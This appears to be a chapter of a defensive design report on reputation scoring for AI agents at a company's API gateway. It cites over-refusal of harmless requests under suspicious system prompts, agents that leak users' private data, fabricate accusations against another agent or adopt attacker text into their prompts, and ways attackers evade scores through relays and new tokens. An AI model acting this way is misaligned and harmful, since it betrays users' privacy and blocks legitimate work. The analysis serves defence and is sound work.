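The experiment measured refusals by agents, not restrictions by a gateway, and it kept no record of callers. The unusual instructions were a deliberately hard test, so the company shouldn't expect its agents to refuse half of their ordinary work. Peigné and colleagues point out that following odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well agents work together, and that they studied one kind of attack in one kind of team.

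The results still matter if a reputation system counts an agent's refusals as security events. A system prompt that made the agent more suspicious would lead it to refuse more unusual but harmless requests. Those refusals would lower the scores of innocent callers, and the gateway would restrict those callers because of a change the company had made. The company should therefore test any safety instruction on harmless requests as well as attacks. That includes the warning paragraph from *Mind Viruses*, however well it stopped the attacks in that study.

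### Remedies and their limits

Graded restriction reduces the harm from each mistake but not how often mistakes happen. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the company restricts about 11 innocent callers for every attacker. At that rate, a restriction is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents from one attacker is more than 11 times the harm it does to one innocent caller.

With the invented costs used earlier, refusing to let a flagged caller upload invoices easily passes this test, since it prevents £1,000 of harm at a cost of £10. Suspending the whole account might cost an innocent supplier £500 in lost work, so it would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than £5,500 of harm per attacker.

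Requiring a second signal can sharply reduce mistakes. Suppose the company restricts a caller only when two detectors agree, and each detector catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent callers. If their errors are independent, the gateway restricts eight attackers and one innocent caller, and precision rises from 8 to 89 per cent.

Two detectors that read the same text will often make the same mistake. If the second also flagged 30 per cent of the innocent callers flagged by the first, the company would restrict about 30 innocent callers and precision would be only 21 per cent. A failed identity check is a better second signal for a suspicious request than another text classifier. An accusation from another agent is a weaker signal, because agents can be manipulated into spreading false ones. Shapira and colleagues got an agent called Ash to do so within minutes.

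Waiting for a second signal also gives an attacker more time. The gateway could refuse calls to the most dangerous tools after the first signal and wait for the second before restricting anything else.

An expiry date ends a mistaken restriction but doesn't prevent another one. The supplier with an 8 per cent daily chance of three false flags would keep its access for about 12 days on average before being restricted. If each restriction lasted seven days, as OpenAI's API suspensions do, the supplier would be restricted more than a third of the time. A supplier whose nightly job always triggered the detector would have access for one day in every eight.

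Chen and colleagues consider a stricter default. If a model refused to deal with a caller any further, the router would block that caller until the agent's owner lifted the block. They recognise that this would create work for owners. An innocent caller would also stay blocked if the owner overlooked the request.

Callers need notice of a restriction so that they can fix a faulty script, stop retrying or complain. When OpenAI suspends API access for suspicious cyber activity, it returns a specific error code that a program can tell apart from an ordinary fault. A more detailed notice would help an honest developer find the request that caused the restriction, but would also help an attacker learn what the detector looks for. The gateway could give the type of event and the date the restriction expires without revealing the exact text or score.

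Appeals can correct mistaken restrictions only if someone answers them. In the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user complained that their account had been restricted to a smaller model because of a warning about suspicious activity. The user said they had followed the security instructions and contacted support, but got no reply. Nobody has verified the complaint, and the warning was about possible account theft, not misuse by the owner.

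The example company could review every case, since 109 restricted callers at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours. Keeping reviewers attentive would be harder. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he concluded from studies of power stations and factories that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. At 8 per cent precision, 11 of every 12 restricted callers would be innocent, so reviewers might soon approve nearly every appeal, including those from attackers.

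Reviewers should also fix the cause of a mistaken restriction. If they restore a supplier's access without changing the nightly job or the detector, the detector will flag the job again that night. An exception for that job would prevent this, but anyone who stole the supplier's token could use the exception too.

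## How can an attacker avoid a bad score or shift it to someone else?

An attacker can escape a bad score by returning under a new name, or delay it by behaving well until an attack is worthwhile. An attacker can also send the attack through someone else's agent, or get an innocent caller accused. There are defences against all of these, but most make things harder for honest callers.

### Returning under a new name

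A caller can escape a bad record by getting a new token. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied a more general form of this trick, in which one person or machine poses as several. He considered networks where computers store files or check results for each other and rely on asking several independent machines. He showed that one machine can always pass as several unless a central authority vouches for identities or the network meets conditions that no large network could meet.

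His argument covers the ways a computer could tell strangers apart. It could give each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power to solve, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest machine could solve ten puzzles and pass as ten machines. If the puzzles came at different times, the attacker could solve them one after another and pass as any number of machines. The computer could instead accept any stranger vouched for by, for example, three machines it already accepts. But once an attacker has three accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of others.

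The example company is in a better position because it issues the tokens itself and so acts as the central authority. How hard it is to escape a bad score then depends on how hard it is to get a new token. The company can tie staff tokens to employment records and suppliers' tokens to contracts, but customers may need only an email address to register. Douceur also warns against relying on an authority without noticing. For example, one storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have undermined that.

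The earlier rule that blocks a caller after two refusals shows how much cheap tokens matter. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the attacker's chances are:

| Tokens he can get | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 50 | 92% |

The attacker needs about ten tokens on average for one success. If a success is worth £1,000 to him, the attack is profitable until each token costs nearly £100.

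Agents make new names even easier to get. If a supplier's software starts a new agent for every task and each agent gets its own token, a bad score lasts only as long as the task. The company should therefore also keep a score for the supplier.

### What honest newcomers pay

The company could give new tokens few privileges, so that a new token is worth no more than one with a bad score. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community could avoid treating newcomers this way. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

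If players can't change their names, they can trust newcomers and deter cheating by punishing cheats for one round. This doesn't work when players can easily change names, because a cheat can avoid the punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The players could agree to all stop cooperating after any cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for good.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large community does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established players sometimes cheat them. The average gain per round is then about:

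1 − α/(2 − α)

If everyone cooperated, the average payoff would be 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is 0.95, so the community loses about 5 per cent of the possible benefit. The loss falls mostly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

Giving new customers few privileges at a gateway may be more wasteful than the losses newcomers bear in the model. Established players in the model gain part of what newcomers lose, but nobody gains when a gateway refuses a new customer a tool. Friedman and Resnick make a similar point about communities that start newcomers on low stakes.

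Distrusting newcomers still makes sense when callers can easily change names, because returning attackers make up a larger share of newcomers than of all callers. Only one in 1,000 of the company's callers is malicious, but if 50 honest callers join each week and its ten attackers each take a new token every week, one in six new tokens belongs to an attacker. If the company made tokens hard to replace, nearly all newcomers would be honest, and restricting them would do little good.

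An entry fee would let the company trust newcomers immediately, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee may keep out poorer people and still be too low to deter richer ones. The company could instead require a refundable deposit. This needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. The company has one, but a false positive could then make an innocent caller lose money as well as access.

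Friedman and Resnick propose limiting each person to one identifier per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies the identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The community never learns the person's name, but the person can't return with a clean record. An innocent caller who was wrongly marked can't start again either, so the company would need a reliable way to correct mistakes. Some honest callers would also be unable or unwilling to prove who they are.

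### Building up trust before an attack

An attacker who can't change names can behave well until the gateway trusts him. DynaTrust's defence is to give bad acts much more weight than good ones. Li and colleagues don't state the weight they used, so suppose that it is 20 and that a caller starts with α and β both at 1:

- After 20 good acts, trust is 21/22, or 0.95.
- One bad act then lowers it to 21/42, or 0.50.
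- To return to 0.90, the caller needs 168 more good acts, because 189/210 is 0.90.

An honest caller pays the same price if the bad act was a false positive. How long recovery takes depends on how many requests the caller makes:

| Trust needed | Further good acts | At 10 a day | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 28 | 3 days | 40 minutes |
| 0.80 | 63 | 6 days | 1.5 hours |
| 0.90 | 168 | 17 days | 4 hours |
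| 0.95 | 378 | 38 days | 9 hours |

The heavy penalty is hardest on honest people who make few requests, because an attacker could write a script that sends 168 harmless requests in minutes. The company could count at most ten good acts a day, but then a busy honest supplier would also need 17 days to reach 168.

Another false flag may interrupt the recovery. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of a caller's requests, the chance of another false flag within the next 168 requests is 82 per cent. This caller's trust would average about 0.83 in the long run. To average 0.90, a caller can have no more than about one false flag in every 180 requests.

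If an operator finds that an event was false, the gateway can remove the event's 20 points from β, which immediately restores trust to at least 0.95. The gateway can do this only if it stores individual events as well as the running score.

A patient attacker can also work out from the penalty how much good behaviour he needs between attacks. With a penalty weight of 20, a caller who commits one bad act for every 80 good ones keeps a long-run trust of about 0.80. Forgetting old evidence can give attackers new chances. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that had turned bad received few requests once the system flagged them. Their bad ratings then faded, other agents tried them again, and the system had to flag them again.

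Lowering a caller's score won't stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because the score falls after the harm is done. A bad score deters only callers who expect to need their access later. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, because players who knew might cheat just before leaving. A supplier about to close and a thief with a stolen token both have little to lose. An attacker might also buy a token with a good record. This is another reason to require a second check for changes of bank details, whatever the caller's score.

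### When the wrong caller gets the blame

In a fleet, an attacker can keep his good score because another caller's token carries the harmful request. Suppose a malicious customer sends the company's support agent a self-replicating injection:

| Step | Token on the request | Security event |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes to the support agent | Customer's | None |
| The support agent asks the research agent for help | Support agent's | None |
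| The research agent asks the finance agent to pay a refund | Research agent's | Refused payment |

The gateway records the refusal against the research agent. The support agent and the customer keep their good scores, and the customer can try again through the mail agent. After a few more refusals, the research agent loses its tools and can no longer serve the staff who rely on it.

A single relay agent can completely hide the source of an attack. In one test, Microsoft Research sent an agent a message telling it to act as another agent's "onboarding buddy", ask about its set-up and report back. The relay agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message. Over five messages, the other agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The questionnaire contained no trace of the attacker, so a search for copied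 text would not have led back to them. A gateway might not have logged a security event, since the agents exchanged only ordinary messages.

Under KYA, when an orchestrator calls another agent and that agent misbehaves, the orchestrator loses trust points and the other agent doesn't. This is fair if the orchestrator gave a harmful order. But in Quadri's loan-office test, the attacker had compromised the document checker and was using it to manipulate the orchestrator. In a case like this, KYA's rule penalises the orchestrator instead of the compromised document checker.

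A token that records the whole delegation chain gives the gateway more to work with. In the example, the finance agent would receive a request marked "customer → support agent → research agent", and each agent would sign its own entry so that later agents couldn't alter it. The gateway could then compare the names over many incidents. Suppose the customer tries several routes and the gateway refuses 12 payments in a day:

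| Name in the chain | Requests that day | Ended in a refused payment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Mail agent | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Research agent | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Malicious customer | 15 | 12 | 80% |

By number of refusals, the support agent looks as bad as the customer. The shares point clearly to the customer.

A compromised agent could discard the chain and present the request as its own scheduled task. The refusal would then count against that agent, which is at least the one the attacker controls.

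### Instructions that arrive in a document

A delegation chain records who asked for the work, but not who wrote the text that changed it. In the earlier example of the poisoned support ticket, the chain starts with the employee who asked for a summary and doesn't include the attacker.

Labelling the text doesn't solve the problem, because the label is lost once a model processes the text. Ko and colleagues explain that every layer of the model mixes its inputs together.

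The gateway could instead log which documents were in the context at each refused call and look for one that recurs. Suppose the company has 10,000 documents and each context contains 40 of them, chosen at random. Two contexts would share an average of 0.16 documents by chance, so a document that was present at two refused calls would be a likely source of the attack.

Real contexts aren't random, and the staff handbook might appear in all of them, so the gateway would need to compare contexts where something went wrong with ones where nothing did. Finding the document doesn't identify the attacker. He may have no token, or he may have edited a web page after an agent saved the link, as a researcher did with Ash's "constitution". If an agent copied the instruction into its memory a week earlier, the original document may not be in the context, so the log would also have to record where each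 memory came from.

### Quarantine and punishment

An agent that has obeyed an injection may still be dangerous, even though the attacker is to blame. The company should restrict it to protect the other agents until someone has removed the attacker's instructions. Restricting it as punishment would achieve nothing, because the agent didn't choose to attack and a low score won't deter the attacker.

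A quarantine should also end differently from a low score, because time or good conduct can restore a score but can't delete an instruction from a startup file. The agent should stay isolated until an operator has cleaned it or, as in DynaTrust, replaced it with a copy that has none of the old memory. It can then go back to work without a penalty. In the example, the company should quarantine both the research agent and the support agent. It should not change the record of the employee who opened the ticket unless the employee's token or computer also seems to be compromised.

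The company can't inspect or replace a supplier's software. It could suspend the token until the supplier says the software is clean, and mark the supplier's record as "compromised" rather than "hostile". But attackers could then claim to be victims. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players who cheat by mistake have to be punished for a similar reason, because others would otherwise cheat on purpose and claim it was a mistake. The company could accept a supplier's first explanation but reduce its access if the problem kept happening, since even an honest supplier is a risk if attackers repeatedly take over its software.

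### Framing an innocent caller

An attacker can also lower the score of an uninvolved agent. Microsoft Research tested this on its internal platform, where scores depend on agents' votes and an agent with a low score loses some of its tools. The attacker got one agent to post a false warning that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few more to support the post.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the activity linked him to the smear. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether the accused agent lost any tools, and one campaign isn't enough to tell how often a smear would work.

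The result is still more worrying than those of Chard and colleagues' simulations, in which slander did little harm as long as slanderers were a small minority. Honest agents in those simulations rated only their own experiences. On Microsoft's platform, agents that the attacker didn't control repeated and embellished the accusation, so he didn't need to control a majority of agents.

Asking other agents to confirm a claim doesn't help if the attacker controls those agents. In another test, Microsoft Research registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the target agents separately about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. One target received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another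 target added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

Many agents complied, though Microsoft Research gives no rate. Some refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". The test targeted private information, but the same three accounts could have confirmed a false accusation. Douceur found this weakness in vouching, where agreement between three accounts is weak evidence if one person controls them all.

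Votes can be a poor guide to trustworthiness even when nobody is manipulating them. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes or with their karma, the platform's own score. Median karma was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for those with high ratings.

If a gateway based its scores only on logged events, the 299 comments wouldn't have changed the accused agent's score, because none of them was a forbidden action by that agent. The attacker would have had to get a security event recorded against the agent. This takes more work, but he could steal the victim's token, trick the victim's agent into proposing a forbidden call, or send a rival supplier a document full of suspicious phrases, which the supplier's software would then pass to the gateway.

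A log is therefore good evidence that a request used a certain token, but weaker evidence that the token's owner was responsible. If the gateway recorded every failed login against the name entered, anyone who knew a supplier's account name could ruin its score. The gateway should count a failed identity check against a caller only if the request also carried that caller's valid token.

An innocent supplier can also defend itself more easily when the accusation names a particular request and time, because an accusation of acting strangely gives it nothing specific to dispute.

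### Sharing scores between organisations

An attacker blocked by one company can move to another that has no record of him. If ten companies each allow him two attempts, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, he has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the companies share a record and all block him after two refusals in total, his chance falls to 10 per cent.

Sharing spreads mistakes in the same way. Suppose an innocent caller deals with all ten companies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that caller:

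| Rule for restricting a caller everywhere | Innocent callers restricted |
|---|---|
| One company's report is enough | 9.6% |
| Two companies must report the caller | 0.4% |

The stricter rule lets an attacker start with a clean record at one more company. It also relies on the companies making mistakes independently. If they all use the same classifier, it could wrongly flag a supplier's harmless nightly job at every company, and ten reports would then reflect the same mistake.

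Companies that exchange scores can also confirm their own errors. If company A lowers a caller's score, company B may copy the low score and report it back to A as new evidence. Companies could prevent this by sharing the original events and naming the company that recorded each one. But Ko and colleagues point out that legal and privacy rules forbid organisations from sharing their entire logs. Organisations also often lack a common authority for identities, so they may be unable to tell whether two accounts belong to the same caller. Voting on whom to trust is risky too, because colluding agents from several organisations could outvote the honest ones.

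Quadri's software shares less. Organisations receive recommendations about how heavily to weight certain risks, and an operator reviews each one before it takes effect. For example, after an incident at one bank, other banks could treat a particular tool as riskier. A recommendation can make an organisation's rules stricter but never looser, so an attacker couldn't use a false one to weaken them, but might still use it to get honest callers restricted. Because the recommendations don't name callers, they can't stop a known attacker from moving to another bank.

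A shared warning helps only if the agents that need it can find it. Chard and colleagues tested whether agents could find the right tool or data source in Cairn by describing their task. The right one appeared among the first five results 34 per cent of the time when most of its reviews were bad, and 72 per cent of the time otherwise. An agent that searches this way and finds no warning can't conclude that a tool is safe.

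Corrections also have to reach everyone who holds a copy of the score. A company that saved a caller's bad score last week will keep using it after the original report is withdrawn, unless it checks again. Chard and colleagues advise users to treat a score as a snapshot and look it up again before acting on it. An expiry date on each shared report would also help, because an outdated copy would stop counting even if nobody corrected it.
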